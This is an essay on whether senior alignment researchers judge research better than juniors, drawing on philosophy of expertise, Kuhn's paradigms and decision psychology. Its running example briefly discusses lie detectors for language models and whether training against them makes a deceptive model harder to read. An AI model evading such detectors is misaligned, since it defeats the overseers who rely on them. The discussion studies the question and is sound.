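# Does Seniority Track Judgment Quality in AI Alignment Research?

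## What seniority and good judgment mean in alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. It is part of AI safety, which also covers the misuse of AI and the policies of governments and companies. Alignment researchers design training methods, test models for deception, study how neural networks arrive at their answers (interpretability), and develop theory about systems more capable than any that exist. They also judge whether a paper is sound, which applicant deserves a grant, and what a new team should try first. Developers now also need human ratings of this kind to train and test AI systems that they want to do some of the research.

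Suppose a small funder can pay for one of two projects. One would build a lie detector, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. The other would test whether training a model until such a detector stops firing makes the model honest or only harder to read. The funder asks two people to rank the proposals. Ruth, who has worked in alignment for three years, prefers the second because developers will be tempted to train against any detector they have. Tomas, who has worked in alignment for six months, prefers the first because without a good detector there is nothing to evade. Both arguments sound reasonable, and the funder has to decide whose ranking to follow.

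Most people would go with Ruth, assuming that people with three years in alignment are right about this kind of question more often than people with six months. That may be true, but it is hard to check, partly because almost everybody in the field is new.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. An earlier count by the same author, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gave roughly 300 and 100 for 2022. If both counts are right, at least half of the technical researchers in 2025 arrived after 2022, and Ruth would have had longer service than about half of her technical colleagues. The figures are rough, since readers pointed out organisations that the 2025 count had missed, and a more thorough search could explain some of the growth. But the literature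 grew too. A commenter on the 2022 count cited an analysis in which new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish informally, rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022.

### Four tasks under one name

An important difference among the tasks called "evaluating research" is whether they have an answer key. An answer key is an outcome, independent of the raters' opinions, that anyone can use to mark a judgment right or wrong.

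If a reviewer of the finished detector paper notices that some of the test questions also appear in the training data, anyone with the data can check within an hour whether the reviewer is right. Predictions can also be checked, but it takes longer. To test a forecast about whether the detector will still work on a model ten times larger, somebody has to run the experiment.

Rating an argument is harder. Suppose the paper reports that the detector catches nearly every lie that researchers instructed a model to tell, and concludes that it would also catch a model that had its own reasons to deceive. The numbers can all be correct and the conclusion still not follow. Logic can expose some bad inferences, but whether this one holds depends on what a deceptive future model would be like, and nobody has such a model to examine. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgments about safety proposals, Baig,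 Joren and Benton (2026) argue that much of this research lacks a check because it often involves forecasting risks from systems that do not exist yet, and because detecting deception requires attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

Ruth and Tomas were ranking proposals by importance, which is the hardest kind of judgment to check. The rejected project never runs, so nobody learns what it would have found, and the funded project may take years to matter, if it ever does. Even full knowledge of the consequences might not settle the ranking, because importance also depends on which harms a person most wants to prevent. The philosopher Iskra Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions often reflect values from outside the expert's domain. If Ruth cares most about a rare catastrophe and Tomas about everyday dishonesty in deployed products, three years of technical work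 does not make Ruth's concern the correct one.

Alignment researchers call skill at this last task, or something close to it, research taste. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a community website where much alignment discussion takes place, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry." By this definition, an intuition qualifies only if the lines of inquiry turn out to be productive, which nobody knows at the time of the ranking. A more usable definition is the ability to tell, before the work is done, which research is worth doing. We would then still need to find out whether a given person has that ability.

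There is no strong reason to expect someone with one of the four abilities to have the others. A researcher who reliably catches bugs and leaked test sets may be poor at judging which projects matter, and vice versa. So evidence that senior people do well at one of the tasks is only weak evidence that they do well at the others.

### Who counts as senior

Seniority means standing in a field, which studies measure by years of work, rank, citations or the esteem of colleagues. In an old and stable discipline, these tend to rise together. In alignment, a researcher can easily be high on one measure and low on another, so the choice of measure can decide who counts as senior.

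Measuring seniority in years requires deciding which years to count. A professor who has worked in machine learning for two decades but turned to alignment last spring has twenty years of experience in one field and less than one in the other. The twenty years probably matter more for catching a statistical error, while time in alignment probably matters more for judging whether an argument about deceptive models repeats a mistake that people made in 2021.

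Rank, meaning job titles and degrees, partly reflects what an employer needed, and alignment organisations are so young that a person can lead a team soon after joining. Citation counts favour work in the venues that citation databases cover, but alignment researchers publish a lot elsewhere. According to the discussion of the 2022 headcount, Alignment Forum posts had multiplied much faster than preprints. A researcher whose best ideas went into forum posts looks junior by this measure. Citations also measure attention, which a paper can attract by being wrong in an interesting way.

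Esteem, meaning what colleagues think of someone, is at least meant to measure quality directly. But colleagues' opinions are what an outsider would want to check. If researchers esteem people whose judgments resemble their own, then esteemed researchers will agree with the field's consensus almost by definition.

### What judgment quality is, and what resembles it

Judgment quality is how often, or how closely, a person's evaluations match the truth or a later outcome. Psychologists call this correspondence. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compares it with a rival standard, coherence, which requires a person's judgments to obey logic and the rules of probability. Coherent judgments can still be wrong. For example, Ruth might rank thirty proposals without contradicting herself, always preferring studies of evasion, and be mistaken every time.

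Confidence is easier to observe than correspondence, and people use it as a substitute. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this the confidence heuristic in *Noise* (2021), their book on variability in human judgment. In a group, confident people carry more weight even when they have no reason to be confident. The book contrasts a political analyst who sounds articulate and convincing with a chess grandmaster who sounds timid and cannot explain some of his moves, and advises more scepticism toward the analyst. Three years of practice at defending one's views would make anybody more fluent, so one would expect Ruth to argue her case more smoothly than Tomas whether or not she is more often right.

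Research skill is a more defensible proxy for good judgment. People who produce excellent research can often recognise it, and the two abilities draw on overlapping knowledge. But producing research also takes persistence and technical speed, which judging it does not, and judging proposals requires assessing approaches one would never choose. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, holds that the ability to advance a science is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an expert in it.

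Another possible measure of judgment is agreement with colleagues. Inter-rater agreement, how often two people who judge the same item independently give the same verdict, is easy to calculate and may be the only measure available when there is no answer key. Baig and colleagues scored AI models by their agreement with experienced researchers for this reason. Agreement carries some information because people who track the truth tend to converge, but so do people who took the same course. If Ruth agrees with other three-year researchers more often than Tomas does, she may have learned to judge more accurately, or she may have learned what people in her position usually think.

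### Experts by accuracy and experts by reputation

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones. An objective expert has more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because the public may be badly misinformed, Goldman also requires the expert to have a "substantial body of truths". The expert must also be able to use that knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an objective expert, whether or not the belief is correct.

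Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones, and the distinction fits alignment well. The primary questions are the ones the field exists to answer. The secondary questions concern the state of the debate, such as what evidence people have produced and how prominent researchers reacted to it. Someone can master the secondary questions and still be largely wrong on the primary ones, and Goldman counts such a person as an expert only in a weak sense. Time in a field almost guarantees progress on the secondary questions. Ruth will know which detectors people have tried, who objected, and what the reply was. She may be no closer to the truth about which project would reduce the danger, and this is hard to tell from talking with her because conversation brings out her knowledge of the debate.

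Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice, such as the funder, can use to choose between two rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records, meaning scored performance on earlier judgments of the same kind. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether an eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking at the sky. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown their expertise even to novices.

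The other sources are weaker than they look. Goldman argues that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever granted them. Agreement from other experts adds weight only so far as those experts could have disagreed, so a guru and a thousand slavish followers count as one opinion. This is a real concern in a field of a few hundred people who read the same forum and learned from the same mentors. Bias can also make seniority a disadvantage. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Alignment researchers can have commercial interests too, and their intellectual interests may be as strong. If Ruth has spent her three years on evasion, her career gains when the funder picks the evasion study. Tomas has had less time to acquire a stake.

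Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw nearly the same distinction from psychology. They say the superiority of true experts can be verified where outcome data exist. Elsewhere, confidence in an expert's judgment rests entirely on the respect of peers, and they call people with that respect respect-experts. They don't mean the term as an insult, and they apply it to many professors, scholars and management consultants. Respect-experts share professional norms, explain their judgments with confidence, quickly fit the facts into a coherent story, and usually have some experience. A teenager can be recognized as a chess prodigy because results prove the skill, but "there are no young prodigies in underwriting", where an insurer's judgment of a risk can't be proven that way and credibility takes years to build.

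That remark implies that where nobody can check results, a community will treat its longer-serving members as better judges whether they are or not. The deference that senior alignment researchers receive is therefore poor evidence that they have better judgment. Intelligence doesn't solve the problem either. The book gives reasons to think that intelligence goes with better judgment, but observes that it also helps people persuade others that they are right. It suggests that medieval astrologers must have been among the most intelligent people of their time.

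### Cognitive islands

Goldman's remedy assumes that the novice will eventually be able to see who was right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks what happens when the novice never can. Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it has tests whose results an average adult can read, such as whether a car starts or an axe hits its target. A domain is subtle if it takes expertise to tell good results from bad, as with proofs in number theory. A subtle domain causes little trouble if it connects to an obvious one. Most people cannot assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a domain that is both subtle and isolated from such checks a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

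Parts of alignment research clearly aren't a cognitive island, Nguyen's term for a domain where only experts can recognise other experts. People can test whether a detector flags planted lies or whether a training method changes a model's behaviour, and this work connects to ordinary machine learning, which has plenty of products that outsiders can try. The claim that a project will matter for much more capable systems has no such connection yet. Nguyen calls the intermediate case a "cognitive swamp", a domain whose tests are so obscure or slow that it works like an island for a time, as high-end finance did before the mortgage crash. Researchers' ability to find errors and predict results can be tested, but their ranking of proposals by importance falls well within the swamp.

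Being there doesn't make expertise useless. Nguyen rejects the argument that only novices need experts and that novices can never find them, because most people who seek advice already know something, as Tomas does. If Ruth keeps raising considerations he had missed, and on reflection he keeps finding her reasons better than his own, he has grounds to think her the better judge, even without an answer key. A complete outsider couldn't do the same. Nguyen borrows an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, in which a university dean cannot assess a job candidate in another discipline and has to depend on the department. The department's members, in turn, often just count the candidate's peer-reviewed publications. A funder without alignment training is in the dean's position, but can count years of service.

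Tomas's method has a flaw, though, which Nguyen thinks is incurable. Tomas judges Ruth's reasons by his own sense of what a good reason is. If that sense is sound, he will pick good advisers who improve it, but if it is badly off, he will pick advisers who share its faults, and checking their reasons will make him more confident in his mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The same flaw rules out any ranking of experts that everyone accepts, since people with different starting views will rank the experts differently. Alignment's most experienced researchers disagree about what the problem is, which leads some to call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field without agreed problems, methods or standards for what counts as a solution. A funder who decides to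 trust senior researchers must still choose which ones, and will choose based on views the funder already holds.

### The entry step and the slope after it

An expertise gradient is a rise in judgment quality with seniority, within a stated group and on a stated task. The choice of group matters as much as the choice of task. In a hypothetical test where people judge which of two completed projects succeeded, outsiders might get 50 per cent right, the same as chance, while junior researchers get 65 per cent and senior researchers 66 per cent. The gradient would be clear if the group included outsiders, but nearly flat among researchers alone.

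In this example, experts beat laypeople by 16 points. Fifteen of those points come from the entry step, from untrained outsider to trained member of the field, and only one comes from the later step, from trained member to senior one. A study that compared senior researchers with the general public would find a large, real effect of expertise, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between Ruth and Tomas. (This assumes that six months is enough to take the entry step. If it isn't, the case for Ruth is a good deal stronger.) Pooling all three groups wouldn't help either. The correlation between seniority and accuracy would be clearly positive, but nearly all of it would come from including the outsiders.

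The size of the slope determines how much a disagreement should move the funder. When two people disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If seniors are right 66 per cent of the time and juniors 65, and their errors are independent, the chance that the senior is right and the junior wrong is 0.66 × 0.35, or 0.231. The chance of the reverse is 0.34 × 0.65, or 0.221. So when they disagree, the senior is right 0.231 / (0.231 + 0.221) of the time, or 51 per cent, and deferring to seniority would be almost the same as flipping a coin. If seniors scored 80 per cent and juniors still 65, the senior would be right in 68 per cent of disagreements, and going with Ruth would be sensible.

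A small difference in judgment between junior and senior researchers is also hard to detect. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (the chance of finding a real effect), a study needs about 170 independent judgments from each group to distinguish one that is right 65 per cent of the time from one that is right 50 per cent of the time. Distinguishing 66 per cent from 65 takes about 35,000 per group. No study of a field with a few hundred researchers will collect that many, so a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a small difference in either direction. Such studies can rule out a large difference, which is more useful for the funder to know.

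The funder might also do better by asking more people. Three juniors who each score 65 per cent and decide by majority would be right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a single senior. This again assumes that their errors are independent, and three juniors who learned the field from the same mentor would probably make many of the same mistakes.

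## What a pre-paradigmatic field is and whether alignment is one

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, began a year among social scientists in 1958 and noticed that they often disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate, while astronomers and chemists rarely did. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he attributed the difference to paradigms. If alignment has no paradigm, it may still have experts, and the funder may still have reason to trust Ruth's judgment over Tomas's.

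### Before and after a paradigm

In Kuhn's main sense, a paradigm is a past achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Students learn a field by working through such achievements and their applications, and afterwards they seldom disagree about fundamentals. Kuhn calls the research they then do normal science.

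Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century had no paradigm. One group of experimenters treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining some of the attractions and repulsions that the others started from. They ran real experiments and mostly read each other's work, but they didn't have to explain the same facts. Kuhn says their debates about methods and standards served more to define schools than to produce agreement. In optics before Newton, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and often wrote as much to answer other schools as to describe nature.

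Then, in the 1740s, members of the fluid school tried to bottle the fluid and produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most electricians, although it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. With it, they could judge which experiments were worth doing. They stopped defending first principles, built specialised instruments, and wrote articles for each other instead of books for the educated public. Those who kept to the older views lost their audience. The Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself become, in Franklin's words, "the last of his Sect". A patron who chose among electricians by their standing in 1750 might well have backed Nollet.

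Kuhn revised his account in a 1969 postscript. He now thought that schools in the early period also have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. A mature field's paradigm identifies puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. Kuhn also stressed that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, often only about a hundred people, rather than to a subject. Alignment has about a thousand people working on it, so it could contain several such groups at different stages.

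### Testing alignment against Kuhn's features

Alignment has rival schools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the problem, thinks current approaches will almost certainly fail. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks researchers can make a lot of progress by building on ordinary machine learning. The views of Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, are closer to Christiano's, while those of John Wentworth, an independent theorist, are closer to Yudkowsky's.

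Alignment researchers agree on the problem, at least in outline. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano begins with points on which he and Yudkowsky agree, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that such systems could arrive without any consensus that they are dangerous. But eighteenth-century electricians also agreed that they were studying electricity, so this agreement is compatible with Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic stage.

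Alignment researchers disagree about methods. In capability amplification, one of Christiano's proposals, a person consults many copies of a modest, trusted AI system, so that the group is more capable than any member. A new system is then trained to imitate the group, and the process repeats. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that there is no concrete set-up in which all the parts of the scheme work at the same time. Christiano replies that these are legitimate difficulties and that he largely agrees with the description of them, but he does not see why they should be fatal. Two of the field's most senior people therefore disagree about whether the proposal is worth pursuing, even though they largely agree on its problems, which are the sort of thing experience teaches researchers to recognize.

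Alignment researchers also lack a shared standard for what counts as a solution. Yudkowsky wants to see a consistent whole before putting much hope in any part, whereas Christiano is willing to leave gaps for further research. Wentworth has a third standard. He says that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers have found robust formulations of their concepts, and that alignment has no such formulations for the things its researchers care about. In his view, foundational research is meant to find them.

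Kuhn expected rival camps to understand each other only partially, and alignment researchers say this about themselves, which would be surprising among chemists. Yudkowsky does not claim to be able to pass an "ideological Turing test" for Christiano's position, which would require stating it so well that a listener would take him for a supporter. Wentworth offers a similar disclaimer when describing Christiano's views.

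### Is judging research easier than doing it?

One of these disputes bears directly on whether Tomas can judge. Christiano thinks evaluating research is much easier than producing it, while Wentworth thinks that in general it isn't. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this is the root of their differences, because if checking is easy, a person can delegate a problem to someone more capable, or to an AI system, and inspect the result. When Wentworth adopts that assumption, most of his other views about AI turn into Christiano's.

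Wentworth argues that the intuition that solutions are easier to check than to find comes from examples such as guessing a password or solving some equations. These problems are all in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. Making sure that a badly written program has no bugs, for example, can be as hard as writing a correct one. Wentworth adds that outsiders often don't know which questions to ask. A beginner runs the program and sees that it works, while a good programmer also asks whether anybody else could understand or modify it.

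Christiano answers that the intuition comes mostly from everyday life, and that a judge doesn't have to accept things that are hard to check. Suppose I ask for a program that eventually stops, and you give me one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one. I can't tell whether it will ever stop, but I can hand it back and ask for another. Christiano grants that in plenty of cases checking is no easier than producing, but doubts that these cases matter much.

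Wentworth replies that this gets you only the properties that are easy to check, and that these do not include all the ones humanity needs to survive. I think this is the stronger point for the funder.

A funder who rejected every proposal that was hard to assess would fund detectors and benchmarks, but would miss any project whose value depends on an argument about future systems. Christiano replies that some easily checked properties still lower the danger. He is right, but it is unclear how much danger remains.

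In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are poor at finding bugs in a large code base, but that once another AI model has flagged a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Human critics can help each other in the same way. If Ruth tells Tomas that the test questions leaked into the training data, Tomas can confirm it even if he couldn't have spotted it himself. This works for flaws that are plain once somebody points them out, but Tomas can't confirm a criticism like "This result won't hold for a more capable model" just by looking.

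If Christiano is right that judging research takes less skill than producing it, six months of training may be enough to learn most of that skill, and further experience should improve judgment only a little. Wentworth's view implies that most juniors can't judge research they couldn't have produced, but it doesn't imply that seniors can. Experience helps only if it teaches people which questions to ask, and where the field lacks the right concepts, nobody may know those questions. Both mainly discuss finished work, so even if Christiano is right, choosing between proposals may still be hard.

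### Shared methods in one part of the field

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. The answer applies equally to research done by people. Carlsmith separates three kinds of work. In the first, success is measured by a number that should go up. The second, which includes a lot of alignment research, is harder to evaluate but resembles normal science. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, where experiments correct mistakes and formal methods such as mathematical proof can settle some questions. The third is conceptual research, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. Carlsmith considers this a weak check, and thinks biology and physics have a better record than philosophy and futurism.

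Some recent alignment work is close to Kuhn's puzzle-solving, in which researchers agree on the problems and on how to tell whether a solution works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten failures, each of which the researchers could measure with public benchmarks or automated audits. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in deployment.

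Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less comfortable with the division. They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but they argue that alignment depends on several where human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see how much harm it does, so they measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and then have to judge how well the result indicates the danger. Even probing a model for bad behaviour, which looks routine, involves many small decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

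Combining results is another such task. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and if it is false all ten would clear the model. Then the chance is at least 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give the same kind of example. The overall assessment can be badly wrong even if nothing in any single paper is wrong.

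Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that the field will correct itself as physics did. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory led them to drop it. In alignment, people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that most alignment research at any given moment could be correct or incorrect without anybody being able to tell which. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is even partly right, empirical alignment has a paradigm for running experiments but not for interpreting them.

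### "No paradigm, so no expertise"

People sometimes move quickly from the field's immaturity to the claim that its senior members know nothing special. Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Alignment has no agreed problems, methods or standards.
2. Without agreed standards, nobody can tell good research from bad.
3. If nobody can tell good research from bad, experience cannot improve anyone's judgment.

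The first premise is true of conceptual work and of judgments about which projects matter. It is mostly false of measurable empirical work, where Ruth and Tomas would accept the same evidence that a detector had failed. Kuhn thought of paradigms as belonging to communities of a hundred or so people, so one part of alignment can have something like a paradigm while another has none.

The second premise rests on a confusion between agreement and truth. Electricians before Franklin had no common standard, but some were closer to the truth than others. They lacked a way to prove it to the other schools. Disagreement does show that some of the people involved are mistaken, which limits how accurate they can be on average, but one school can still be right. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about the funder, who has no neutral way to find out which school is right.

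The third premise is nearly right, because skill usually depends on learning how past judgments turned out. But even without a paradigm for alignment, researchers can get feedback on smaller questions, and some useful knowledge doesn't require feedback. Ruth may know that somebody tried an idea in 2023 and why it failed. If she came from statistics or medicine, she may know how to design a control group or recognise that two studies share a hidden assumption. Engineers who certify aircraft have methods for combining pieces of evidence that aren't independent, and knowing those methods helps a researcher assess the ten papers above.

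But such knowledge can go stale. An approach that failed because the models of 2023 were too weak might succeed now, and the person who remembers the failure best may be the slowest to try again. This knowledge also helps more with finding errors than with ranking projects by importance. So the argument doesn't prove that seniors have no better judgment, but it does remove one reason to assume they do. It gives no reason to prefer juniors either, since they have had no more feedback than seniors.

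### Did older scientists resist better theories?

A more pessimistic view is that experience makes judgment worse when a field is about to change. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked instead to "young and rising naturalists". The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Kuhn quotes both, but sees more than stubbornness in the resistance. Researchers persist with hard problems because they are confident that the existing paradigm will solve them, and the same confidence makes them slow to give it up. Kuhn also thought that most older scientists accept the new paradigm in the end.

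Planck's own career is a poor illustration of the principle. His ideas about heat seem to have gained acceptance within little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument, was fourteen years older.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Planck's idea on British scientists who were working when Darwin published in 1859. Among the great majority who accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The minority who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the others, which weakly supports Planck.

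Messeri (1988) found nearly the reverse for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust is made of large moving plates. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and recorded the year each began to assume in their work that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963, when most geologists still thought the idea disreputable, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who adopted the idea in 1964, the gap was twenty-three years. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed as younger scientists adopted the idea too.

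Messeri attributes this to risk, since an established geologist could safely back an unpopular theory and a young one often couldn't. The early adopters were right, but their seniority may therefore not be evidence of better judgment. Publications show only what people were willing to say in print, so some younger geologists may have been convinced and kept quiet. The early adopters were also few, so their being older than average doesn't mean that most older geologists agreed with them.

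Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of several hundred eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. According to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, the number of articles by people who had never collaborated with the dead scientist rose by 8.6 per cent on average, and these newcomers' work included a surge of highly cited papers. The star's former collaborators published less. Eminent people can apparently keep others out of a subfield, perhaps without trying to. These findings don't show that they had misjudged the outsiders' ideas, because newcomers may have been reluctant to compete with them, and citations measure attention as well as quality.

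These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, point out that some studies count the arrival of new people and others the departure of old ones, and that the balance between the two can change over time. Hull and Messeri tracked individuals changing their minds, while Azoulay tracked who entered a subfield. Timing matters too. If Messeri is right about risk, older scientists should be overrepresented among the first adopters of a disreputable theory, and younger ones should catch up once it is respectable.

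The Darwin and plate tectonics studies are also limited as evidence about judgment because both start from theories that were eventually accepted. Some twentieth-century geologists proposed that the Earth was expanding. A geologist who embraced every unorthodox idea would have accepted moving continents early, and would look like an excellent judge if the study left out the expanding Earth theory. To measure judgment, a study would have to include new theories that failed and credit the scientists who rejected them.

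Work on scientists' openness to new ideas has the same gap, but one result is suggestive. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to see who built on recent ideas. Younger researchers did so more often than older ones. The teams most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author, who in biomedicine usually does most of the work, and an experienced last author, who usually supervises it.

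## When experience turns into skilled judgment

Ruth has worked in alignment two and a half years longer than Tomas. Whether that has made her a better judge depends on what she could learn in that time, and people learn much more from experience in some occupations than in others. Experienced fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse, while experienced stockbrokers are poor at predicting how stocks will perform, though they may feel just as sure.

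### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival traditions, gives a good account of the difference. Gary Klein works in naturalistic decision making, whose researchers watch experienced professionals and try to learn what they notice. When Klein and colleagues studied fire commanders in the 1980s, they expected the commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually considered only one. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a response that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and turned to another only if they couldn't make it work.

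Other researchers in this tradition interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but careful questioning about particular cases revealed the cues they used. A few of these were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Daniel Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies the errors people make when they judge by intuition. In the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

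This tradition has also produced many studies comparing experts with simple statistical formulas. In a meta-analysis of 136 of them, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Lewis Goldberg found one reason formulas do better. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, and built a formula for each clinician that copied how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, applied the same way every time, so the clinicians must have been losing accuracy through inconsistency.

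Kahneman and Klein found that they mostly agreed about when experience turns into skilled judgment. Both accept a definition from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of research on chess masters, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert notices a cue in the situation, recalls information associated with it, and finds the answer in that information.

### The two conditions

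Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition follow from the idea that intuition is recognition. There must be something to recognise, and the person must have had a chance to learn it.

One condition for skilled judgment is a valid environment, a setting in which observable cues are stably linked to outcomes. Buildings usually show early signs that they will collapse. Stocks give almost no public sign that their price will rise, because traders would already have bought them if they did. Kahneman and Klein group long-range political forecasting with stock picking because Philip Tetlock found that experts forecast no better than newspaper readers. A valid environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose plenty of hands but their skill shows over many of them.

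The other condition is enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give weather forecasters as the standard example. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether the prediction was right, and repeats this for years. When forecasters in one study gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time.

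Experience in a valid environment can still leave a person unprepared for a kind of case they have never seen. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who faced a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding. The physics of fire had not changed, but the firefighters had never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

Both conditions apply to tasks rather than to people or professions. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Experts have trouble noticing it in themselves, since an auditor's success with accounts receivable will make a guess about fraud feel better founded than it is.

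If a proposal strikes Ruth as wrong and she can't say why, the funder shouldn't dismiss her concern, since the nurses couldn't explain their judgments either. But the nurses had seen many infants and learned which ones became ill. The funder needs to know whether Ruth has made many judgments of this kind and learned how they turned out.

### Which occupations produce experts

By 1992, decision researchers had found that experts often judge poorly, while cognitive scientists had found their abilities impressive. Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) attributed this apparent contradiction to the kinds of experts each group had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at people who judge things that stay constant, as in physics.

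Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks that give feedback and can be broken into parts. It also helps if the experts agree about what they are looking at, if objective analysis and decision aids are available, and if people expect some errors. Experts tend to do badly when the problem keeps changing, each case is unique, and only subjective analysis is available.

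Checking whether test questions leaked into a detector's training data has nearly all the favourable features. Ranking alignment proposals has nearly all the unfavourable ones. The models keep changing, the question is how a system will behave, the experts disagree, and no two proposals are alike. The nearest occupation on Shanteau's lists is probably the personnel selector, who also has to bet on candidates before seeing how they develop. (A field can improve its position. If somebody invented a reliable test for deception, judging proposals about deception would gain several of the favourable features at once.)

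### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Missing feedback leaves people unskilled, but misleading feedback can be worse. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were obvious. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues, and they did develop typhoid, because he was spreading it between them on his hands. Each correct diagnosis gave him more reason to trust the method.

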